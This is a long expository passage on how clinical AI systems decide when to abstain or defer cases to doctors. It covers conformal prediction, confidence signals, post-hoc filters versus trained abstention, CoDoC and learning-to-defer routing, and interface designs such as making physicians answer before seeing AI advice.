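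The 90% is an average over patients, so this man's list may have a higher or lower chance of containing his diagnosis. Suppose that 90% of patients have common conditions and their lists contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, while the other 10% have rare conditions and their lists contain it only 45% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee is met. If the hospital then opens a specialist clinic and patients with rare conditions become 30% of the total, the average falls to 80%, even though the model is as accurate as before on each group. The doctor's screen wouldn't show the change, so the hospital would have to keep comparing the lists with confirmed diagnoses to detect it.

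The guarantee also does not apply separately to lists with only one answer, which doctors are most likely to act on. Terven and colleagues point out a similar problem with conformal methods for abstention, which limit wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those where the system withholds its answer. If a system releases wrong answers for 5% of patients but answers for only 10%, half of the answers it releases are wrong.

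In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used conformal lists to measure how uncertain language models were about multiple-choice questions from medical exams and a medical question bank. They set the target at 90% and took longer lists to mean more uncertainty. In some versions of the questions, they had another model delete details needed to find the answer. In others, they added an option to abstain.

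A good clinical model should be much less certain when key details are missing. Yet adding an option to abstain generally lengthened the models' lists of possible answers far more than deleting key details did. Some of that increase may have come simply from having one more option to list. The models abstained most when they had the option and the details were missing, so the missing details did have some effect. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

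### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Outside multiple-choice exams, a language model writes free text and doesn't assign a probability to each possible diagnosis, so researchers must measure confidence some other way.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average the probabilities the model gave to the words and word pieces (tokens) it wrote | Can be low for a right answer in unusual wording |
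| Self-assessment | Ask the model for a percentage, or ask it whether its answer is true and read off the probability of "True" | Often too high |
| Agreement between samples | Generate several answers and check how many of them mean the same thing | Takes several runs, and misses errors that the model makes every time |
| Probe of hidden states | Train a small classifier to predict errors from the model's internal activity | Needs graded answers and access to the model's internals |

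A hospital that reaches a commercial model over the internet usually can't use probes, and it may not get token probabilities either. Machcha and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models for this reason. Such a hospital is left with self-assessment and agreement between samples.

Signals that take more computation are not always much better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different signals predicted which mathematics problems the small model Qwen3-4B could solve. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76.

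They also trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good decisions, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 without writing out a solution first. A simpler method, training models to imitate the correct decision labels, damaged the problem-solving ability they were supposed to assess. Across six models, performance on mathematics fell to an average of about a third of its original level. A hospital that customizes a model to be more cautious should therefore check that the model can still do its work.

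A model whose confidence reliably predicts its errors may still abstain at the wrong point. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found that its error rate fell steadily as its confidence rose.

In the 2026 experiments, when Gemma had no threshold to follow, it abstained only when its confidence dropped below about 39%. By Chow's rule, that suits a user who considers a referral 0.61 times as bad as an error, a ratio far too high for most clinical uses. When given a threshold, Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

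### Training the model or filtering its answers

Developers can train a model to abstain, or let it answer everything and use a separate filter to withhold low-confidence answers. Models trained to abstain have often looked better in published comparisons. Zhang and colleagues asked whether these models are really better at choosing when to abstain.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A method withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, so 16 of the remaining 70 are wrong, or 23%. If training has also turned five more wrong answers into right ones, only 11 of the 70 are wrong, or 16%. The method now looks better at the same coverage, but the improvement has nothing to do with abstaining. In general,

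selective risk = r/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

where *r* is the original error rate and *c* is the coverage. *A* is *answering ability*, the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. *D* is *distinguishing ability*, the share of withheld questions that the model originally got wrong.

The researchers applied this to TruthRL, a method that trains a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL models declined to answer wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter using plain token probability and 84.6% for one using agreement in meaning between samples. TruthRL's remaining advantage was better answers, with about five net corrections per 100 questions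 answered.

If better answers account for the advantage, developers could train for accuracy alone and use a separate filter to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select." The first stage rewards right answers and gives no credit for abstaining. The second adds a confidence signal and a threshold without changing the model. The table shows average selective risk when a probe supplies the confidence signal. Coverage is the same within each row but differs between rows.

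| Method for training abstention | Trained to abstain | Original model with a filter | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (average of three versions) | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Filtering the original model was enough to beat two of the three methods. The lead over TruthRL, the strongest of them, is less certain. TAPS had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B. It did slightly worse on the other two models.

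The better argument for a filter is that it lets different users of the same model set their own thresholds. An emergency department, for example, may want a very different threshold from a routine screening clinic. TruthRL instead fixes the coverage during training. Even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. A filter is also easier to audit, because a hospital can see the score and the threshold that caused each abstention.

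Filters can be trained. Terven and colleagues used 8,000 graded examples to train a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were right. On the trivia questions, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on the second set of questions, 43.0% of the answers the new filter released were wrong, and withholding every answer would have scored better. Their attempts to train the answering model itself were inconclusive.

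### Telling the model what an error costs

Telling the model the threshold and letting it decide when to abstain would be simpler. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose this for tests of language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess can only help. A model tuned to do well on such tests will tend to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that no model will be right about everything, since some questions have no available answer, but a model can avoid false answers by abstaining.

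Under the proposal, the test prompt includes the scoring rule. In the version that Moon (2026) describes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns the threshold *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four of the most capable models of the time. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

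Other models hardly responded to the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. When the penalty is 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

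Wang and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence and applied the threshold themselves. With penalties of 10 points or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score on the hard exam from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini-3-Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models still scored below 0, the score for withholding every answer, probably because they were overconfident. Gemini-3-Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on this exam and was off by about 50 percentage points on average.

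Moon's experiment shows how easily the effect of a prompt's wording can be mistaken for caution. He tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain," the rate rose to 91%. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and ignoring the threshold. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. A developer who saw only the rise to 91% might conclude that the models had started to follow the threshold.

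These models were often wrong, so abstaining on nine questions in ten could be reasonable. But when the threshold was low, an external filter that applied it to the models' recalibrated self-assessments let many more answers through.

| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Share of those right | Answered with the outside filter | Share of those right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
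| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The filter scored clearly better than the one-line instruction at 0.5. At 0.75 there was no clear difference, and at 0.9 the gain was very small. The filter also had an advantage because it was recalibrated on the same questions it was tested on. When Moon recalibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another, it sometimes did worse than the one-line instruction.

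Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3, to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although a lower threshold should have led to more answers. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and asking it to reply in a few words raised that share to more than 90%. A hospital's instructions to a model could easily include such a request, and whoever added it would have no reason to think it affected safety.

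Most of these results come from small open models answering factual questions from memory. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, Terven and colleagues used one with 14 billion, and Moon used none above 32 billion. The evidence on commercial models comes from the Kalai test of four frontier models, the Wang experiments on mostly smaller and cheaper ones, and the exam questions of Machcha and colleagues. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026 or a system in use with patients. Stronger models make fewer errors, and the frontier models at least moved in the right direction when the threshold rose. Moon's test could be used to check cheaply whether today's best models follow a threshold closely enough for a hospital to rely on it. Until someone runs that test, a hospital has good reason to apply the threshold outside the model and to calibrate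 it on its own patients.

### What abstention costs the professional

A system that abstains well leaves people with the hardest cases. In the ten-patient example, the model is wrong about 20% of all the patients but about half of the four for whom it withholds an answer at a threshold of 0.8. If those patients are hard for the doctor too, the expected loss from a referral is higher than her overall error rate suggests. Suppose she gets 15% of all patients wrong but 35% of the withheld ones. Adding 0.05 for her time, the expected loss from a referral is 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.4, and the threshold should drop to 0.6. If the hospital keeps it at 0.8, the system will withhold answers that have a 70% chance of being right and leave those cases to a doctor who is right 65% of the time. A better rule would account for her accuracy on each kind of case.

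An adjunct system could also show the doctor an uncertain recommendation, since she makes the decision and could weigh it alongside other evidence. Withholding it protects her from following bad advice but also deprives her of advice that is right more often than not. Which matters more depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad. The abstention experiments described here can't settle this, because they tested models alone and did not measure how people performed after a model abstained.

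In a split caseload, abstention also changes the doctor's work. If the system keeps the 80 easiest patients in every 100, the other 20 will probably take the doctor far more than a fifth of the time she used to spend on all 100. She also loses the routine cases that gave her a rest and kept her familiar with what normal looks like. A hospital that cut its staff in proportion to the share of cases the system handles would leave the remaining doctors short of time for the patients who need it most.

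The doctor also has to notice that the system has abstained. In the flight-simulator experiments, people who had an automated aid often missed problems that it did not announce. A doctor could similarly take an empty space where a warning usually appears to mean that the patient is at low risk. For the man whose blood count is missing, the system should display that it has made no estimate because it lacks the count, so that the doctor can order the test.

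## Which cases should go to a person?

A confidence threshold doesn't account for which cases the doctor is good at. A case should go to her when she is more likely than the model to get it right, so the system needs an estimate of her accuracy as well as the model's.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that screens for melanoma and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is wrong about them even more often, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper's method, *learning to defer*, takes the doctor's accuracy into account.

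### The best possible rule

Learning to defer scores the model and the person as one system. Let *s* be 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. Training then looks for the answers and the routing that minimize

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty per referral, as in Chow's rule, if the person's loss is the same on every case. The two methods differ only because people are better at some cases than at others.

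When all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to refer a case if the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about it, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, include a cost *c* for the person's time. The system should then refer a case when

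P(person is right) − P(model is right) ≥ c

Here are four invented patients with skin lesions. As in the earlier example, the doctor's time counts as 0.05 errors per case and she is right 85% of the time on average, so the confidence threshold is 0.8.

| Lesion | Chance the model is right | Chance the doctor is right | Confidence rule | Expert-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole, clear photograph | 0.95 | 0.97 | Model | Model |
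| Mole partly hidden by hair | 0.60 | 0.90 | Doctor | Doctor |
| Pale lesion without pigment | 0.70 | 0.55 | Doctor | Model |
| Mole with earlier photographs on file | 0.85 | 0.98 | Model | Doctor |

The doctor does well on the last mole because she can check whether it has grown, while the model has only today's photograph. Each rule refers two patients to her, so her workload is the same. But the confidence rule leads to 0.75 expected errors and the expert-aware rule to 0.47. Adding 0.10 for her time brings the totals to 0.85 and 0.57. If she examined all four patients, the total would be 0.80, so here the confidence rule is worse than not using the model.

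### Learning the rule from past cases

A real system has to learn these chances from past cases, but training it by directly minimizing the number of mistakes doesn't work. Training adjusts a model in tiny steps, each in a direction that lowers its loss. A tiny step usually changes no decisions, so the number of mistakes stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore minimize a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the count of mistakes. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it perfectly would lead to the same decisions as minimizing the number of mistakes.

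Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more answer on the model's list. For each training case, the loss is

−log P(true answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P("defer")

Raising the probability of the true answer always lowers the loss. Raising the probability of "defer" also lowers it when the expert was right, so the model splits probability between them. With ideal training, each answer's share is proportional to its chance of being right. For the pale lesion, the model's best answer gets 0.70/1.55, or 45%, and "defer" gets 0.55/1.55, or 35%, so the model keeps the case.

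A simpler approach is to train one model to diagnose and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare their estimates. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fall short when the diagnostic model is too simple to learn every kind of case. Joint training allows such a model to be less accurate on the cases that the expert handles well and more accurate on the rest.

### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a medical system of this kind built at Google and DeepMind. It adds routing to a diagnostic AI that the hospital cannot modify. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the image. It estimates whether the AI or the clinician does better at each score, and smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases can't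 distort the rule. It typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and sends the other patients to a clinician.

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers interpret each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The version in *Nature Medicine*, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), reports 25% fewer false positives than this standard procedure, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. The preprint's figures imply a somewhat smaller improvement, from about 39 false positives per 1,000 women without cancer to 31.

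When CoDoC decided which people in Bangladesh should have a tuberculosis test after a chest X-ray, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems but did not help with the other two. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for referral and trained the rule on the test data. Even with these advantages, the rule was barely better than the two AI systems alone. Both systems were so much more accurate than the radiologists that there was hardly any range of scores where a radiologist would have done better. As models improve, there will probably be more tasks where referring cases to a person adds little accuracy.

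CoDoC also can't tell apart two patients with the same score, even if the doctor is good at one kind of case and bad at the other. In the mammography test, though, it referred more women over 70, for whom the AI did worse than the readers. It had no access to their ages, so the scores evidently carried some of that information.

DeepMind's announcement, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), describes the research as purely theoretical, because it used historical data and no clinic had tried the system. The idea has since spread to other kinds of scan. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies it to staging liver scarring, where radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the model was better at recognizing early disease. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments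 by 73.7% to 92.0%.

### When the experts change

A routing rule learned from one group of doctors may not suit their replacements, though CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every mammogram reader whose opinions it had not seen in training. But those readers worked in the same screening program as the ones it was trained on, and replacing a specialist with a trainee is a bigger change.

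*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) proposes a method that needs no retraining when staff change. The system first uses conformal prediction to list the plausible answers. If the list has one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it sends the case to whoever has the best record of telling the listed answers apart. Suppose the list for a patient contains ulcer and varices. One doctor is right 90% of the time overall but only 70% on that pair, while another is right 80% overall and 95% on the pair. The system sends the case to the second doctor. When a doctor joins or leaves, the hospital only has to update the doctors' records.

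The researchers tested this on small everyday photographs that 2,571 people had labeled. The best version of the combined system was right 99.57% of the time, compared with 92.39% for the model alone and 98.95% for the most accurate available person, chosen in hindsight for each image. These figures use the setting that gave the highest accuracy, which makes the method look somewhat better. The paper also reports up to 11 times less work per person consulted, but mostly because the work was spread among more people. The system still sent 5,645 of 9,000 photographs to a person.

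The method also needs a good record of each person's past answers. With about 15 answers per person for each of the ten categories, it did no better than the best available person, and with fewer it did worse. A hospital has far more than ten diagnoses, many of them rare. The method also assumes that a doctor is equally good at every case of the same disease, but a doctor is probably not equally good at diagnosing melanomas with and without pigment.

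### Too few records and too few staff

Most learning-to-defer methods need even more data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, 2023) notes that they require a prediction from every expert on every training case. For 20 doctors and 5,000 scans, that means 100,000 readings, but usually only one doctor reads each scan. The records become even less complete once routing begins, because doctors then decide only the cases the system refers to them. A hospital could fill this gap by also sending them a random sample of the other cases.

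Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, on the theory that their errors follow common patterns. Other researchers use simulated people instead. *FiFAR* (2023) provides predictions from 50 synthetic fraud analysts and uses them to test routing under limited staff capacity in 300 scenarios. Simulation makes complete records possible, but a method that works with simulated analysts may still fail with real analysts, whose habits may be harder to predict.

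The best rule for a single case can refer more cases than the staff can handle. If the doctors form one interchangeable group, raising *c* until the number of referrals fits their capacity solves this. If the doctor in the skin example can examine only one patient, she should see the one whose mole is partly hidden, because she raises the chance of a right answer by 0.30 in that case, compared with 0.13 for the mole with earlier photographs.

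Assigning cases gets harder when the doctors differ in accuracy. Suppose one doctor is right on 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, another is right on 94% and 60%, and each has time for one case. If an easy case arrives first and goes to the better doctor, the hard one goes to her colleague, and the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. Swapping the cases would reduce it to 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. Leitão warns that assigning each case in turn to the best available person wastes the strongest staff on cases that others could handle almost as well.

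Staff shortages are especially dangerous with a jointly trained model. If training has left it weak on the cases that specialists handle, it can't fill in when they are away. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, lists changes in expert availability as an open problem and notes that an attacker might overload the experts.

### When patients or data change

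A routing rule may also fail when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat different patients. Both the diagnostic model and the estimate of whether the model or the clinician is better at each case may become less accurate. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, suspected that plain measures of a model's uncertainty would work better than learned routing on unfamiliar data. They compared the two on a large set of eye data and concluded that uncertainty measures may be a promising choice. The expert-aware rule is better in theory, but a hospital whose patients are changing may do better with the simpler rule based on uncertainty.

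*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that choose between routing policies by estimating how much uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data. In tests on fraud detection, both of the paper's methods beat the best existing ones while allowing for limited staff, few human decisions and errors that differ in seriousness.

An algorithm may still outperform people on cases that differ only slightly from its training data. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) therefore uses an adjustable threshold for how unfamiliar a case must be before it goes to a person, although sending every unfamiliar case would be simpler.

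Even with stable data, the routing model's choice between the AI and the professional can be uncertain. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) let the model return both "defer" and "don't defer" when the evidence doesn't settle which is better. They report safer decisions on tasks that included classifying images and hate speech. A hospital could send cases with both answers to a doctor by default, though this would mean more referrals.

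Taking uncertainty into account can reduce the number of cases sent to a person. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added it to a learned routing rule for detecting fluid around the lungs. Referrals fell from 69% of patients to 36%, while the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, stayed the same.

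### Dividing the cases or advising on all of them

Even when the routing works well, the machine decides every case it doesn't refer to a person. In one version of the mammography test, CoDoC needed 15% of a single reader's workload, so no one would have read the mammograms of about 85% of the women. For those women, changing the AI's output would always change the result, which is an influence of 1. Such a system is not an adjunct, even though doctors decide some of the cases.

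*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) also classes such systems separately from those in which a person reviews every prediction. Dividing the cases may well be more accurate, and a hospital may have good reasons to choose it. But a hospital that does so should not tell patients that a doctor makes every decision, and it has to check the unreferred cases in some other way, such as through regular audits.

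A hospital can't necessarily use a jointly trained system to advise doctors instead of referring cases to them. Leitão notes that the model's training gives little weight to the cases it would refer, so its advice is poor on the cases doctors are meant to decide. Methods that add routing to a finished model, such as CoDoC and the one from Soen and colleagues, avoid this problem because they leave the model unchanged.

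An adjunct system can use the routing score without deciding any cases itself. For example, it can use the score to order a radiologist's scans so that, while she is fresh, she reads the ones where her judgment is likely to help most. She still reads and decides them all. But the order may influence her if she learns that scans near the bottom are usually normal and starts to read them less carefully.

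The score can also help choose which cases get a second reader. The best candidates are those where the first doctor is likely to be wrong and a colleague would probably notice. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) explores a related approach, using data from a chest X-ray aid already in use to predict where radiologists will disagree with the aid, so that those X-rays can get extra attention. The average disagreement rate was 6.5%. The paper estimates that the approach would reduce clinicians' workload by 4.8% even if 5% of disagreements on urgent findings received a second read, but it would first have to predict fewer disagreements that don't occur.

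### Does a referral change how people judge?

Most tests of routing combine a model's answers with decisions that people made earlier, without knowing that a machine would pass them the case. These tests assume that a doctor judges a case the same way whether or not a machine referred it to her. Two experiments show that telling people about the referral can affect their answers, for better or worse.

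In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people online whether pictures from wildlife cameras showed an animal. Each person judged 80 pictures that a model had deferred, selected so that the model's guess was right on exactly half. The researchers varied whether people saw the guess, a message that the model had deferred, both or neither.

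People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither the message nor the model's guess, and 61.9% when they saw only the message. The researchers suggest that people took the message to mean the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, though they didn't measure how long people spent. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy overall. When the guess was wrong and appeared without the message, people were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. The pictures that misled the model were also hard for people, which made people easier to sway.

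The results were less encouraging for clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians treated written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians judged three cases unaided and then six with a model's predictions. For half the clinicians, the system withheld predictions that were likely to mislead and showed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message was not an opinion about whether the patient had the disease.

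The table shows the results for conditions where the model's prediction was wrong, along with the few right predictions that the system also withheld.

| What the clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

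Withholding bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the instructions, or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other diseases. For example, if the system rated pneumonia as likely and deferred on heart failure, pneumonia would come to mind more easily.

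The clinicians always judged the unaided cases first, so tiredness may have added to the later errors. The message had a smaller effect on clinicians who had used decision-support tools before. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

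The settings may explain why the message helped in one experiment and not in the other. The people looking for animals had one question to answer, and they learned from the message only that it was difficult. The clinicians had three questions about each patient and could see the model's answers to some of them. A hospital system that checks for many diseases at once will usually be more like the clinicians' experiment.

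The routing rule should therefore use the doctor's chance of being right after she sees the referral message, which may be higher or lower than her accuracy without AI. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 7 percentage points less accurate with the message than without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the doctor in the skin example also lost 7 points, her accuracy on the mole with earlier photographs would fall from 0.98 to 0.91. Referring it would then improve the chance of a right answer by only 0.06, barely more than the 0.05 needed to justify her time.

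## Can the interface make professionals think for themselves?

In the experiment with referral messages, one line on the screen changed how clinicians treated their patients. Designers of adjunct systems try to use such effects. They choose when the doctor sees the advice, how much work she must do to get it and what appears next to it, hoping she will weigh the advice before accepting it.

An interface change is useful if it makes clinicians accept less wrong advice without reducing their acceptance of right advice so much that patients are worse off overall. Hiding all advice would eliminate over-reliance, but also every benefit of the system. Many experiments measure only how people respond to wrong advice or only how they respond to right advice, and few involve professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people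 followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, and 20 of them used novices.

### Advice before or after the doctor's own answer

A doctor who sees a suggested diagnosis first may look mainly for findings that fit it. If she has to give her own diagnosis first, she can compare the advice with it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders on 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had prompted to discuss cases with a colleague. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients.

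The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answer, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answer. In both groups, the system could also show where it and the physician disagreed and critique each diagnosis. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

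| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The 75% in the table is the AI-second group's score on its own first answers, so looking at each case twice may explain some of that group's rise to 82%.

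Seeing the AI first probably helped physicians because they relied on it and it was better than they were unaided. The trial did not separate right advice from wrong advice, so it can't show which order made physicians better at telling them apart. Advice can still do harm when it comes after a first answer. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's analysis, and fell in 12.

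Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians who saw the AI's answer first anchored on it, as radiologists had in an earlier study. They have more direct evidence that the AI anchored on the physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, they counted how often all three of a physician's diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answer, and in 3% when it had not. The prompt had instructed the model to ignore that answer. The 3% overlap also suggests that physicians who saw the AI's list first did not simply copy it.

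A doctor who asks an AI system for a second opinion and gets her own opinion back may become more confident in a mistake. To avoid this, the system should analyze the case before it receives her answer, and keep that analysis unchanged when comparing it with hers.

Answering first also added about a minute per case for the AI-second group, or a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

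In another experiment, reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians did best when they saw the AI's advice only after making their own diagnosis. The others received the advice together with the case or received none, and all of them thought aloud as they worked. Those who saw the advice after their own diagnosis examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, so their extra skepticism evidently did not make them reject all advice.

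Some studies of older diagnostic software, however, found that suggestions helped when they came before a physician had formed a first idea, but hardly helped afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on an answer may defend it. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI system's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. Agreement is a reasonable sign that an answer is right, but it doesn't help when the psychologist and the system make the same mistake.

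### Making people work for the advice

Asking for an answer first is an example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a device that interrupts quick, intuitive judgment and makes a person reason when deciding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs," and rules that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

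Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They analyzed data from 199 lay people online, who looked at pictures of meals, chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and then chose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the pictures.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The researchers expected people to form their own idea during the wait, and to read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it or if it contradicted their own answer. These three forcing designs produced similar results, so the table combines them. It covers the first choice, finding the main source of carbohydrates.

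| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, though people still did far worse than people without AI on the questions where the AI's advice was wrong. But their accuracy over all questions hardly changed. The AI's advice was right on nine of every twelve questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on these fell from about 72% to about 67%. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice, or miss it because they never asked for it.

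To see who benefited, the researchers also divided participants by *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people high in this trait, forcing cut the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers worry that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. The evidence is thin, because the two drops are not very different and the share of right answers on these questions rose by about as much in both groups. The difference is clearer when participants also had to pick the best substitute, because only those high in need for cognition improved significantly.

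Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though people low in need for cognition liked and trusted them about the same. Across all the designs, the versions people liked and trusted least were the ones that helped them most on questions with wrong advice. A hospital that chooses an interface by asking staff which they prefer may therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through. Some dislike of demanding designs is to be expected. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort, whatever the task.

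Later results are mixed. The two experiments on order tested physicians who had to answer first, and there is much less evidence on professionals who have to wait or ask. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

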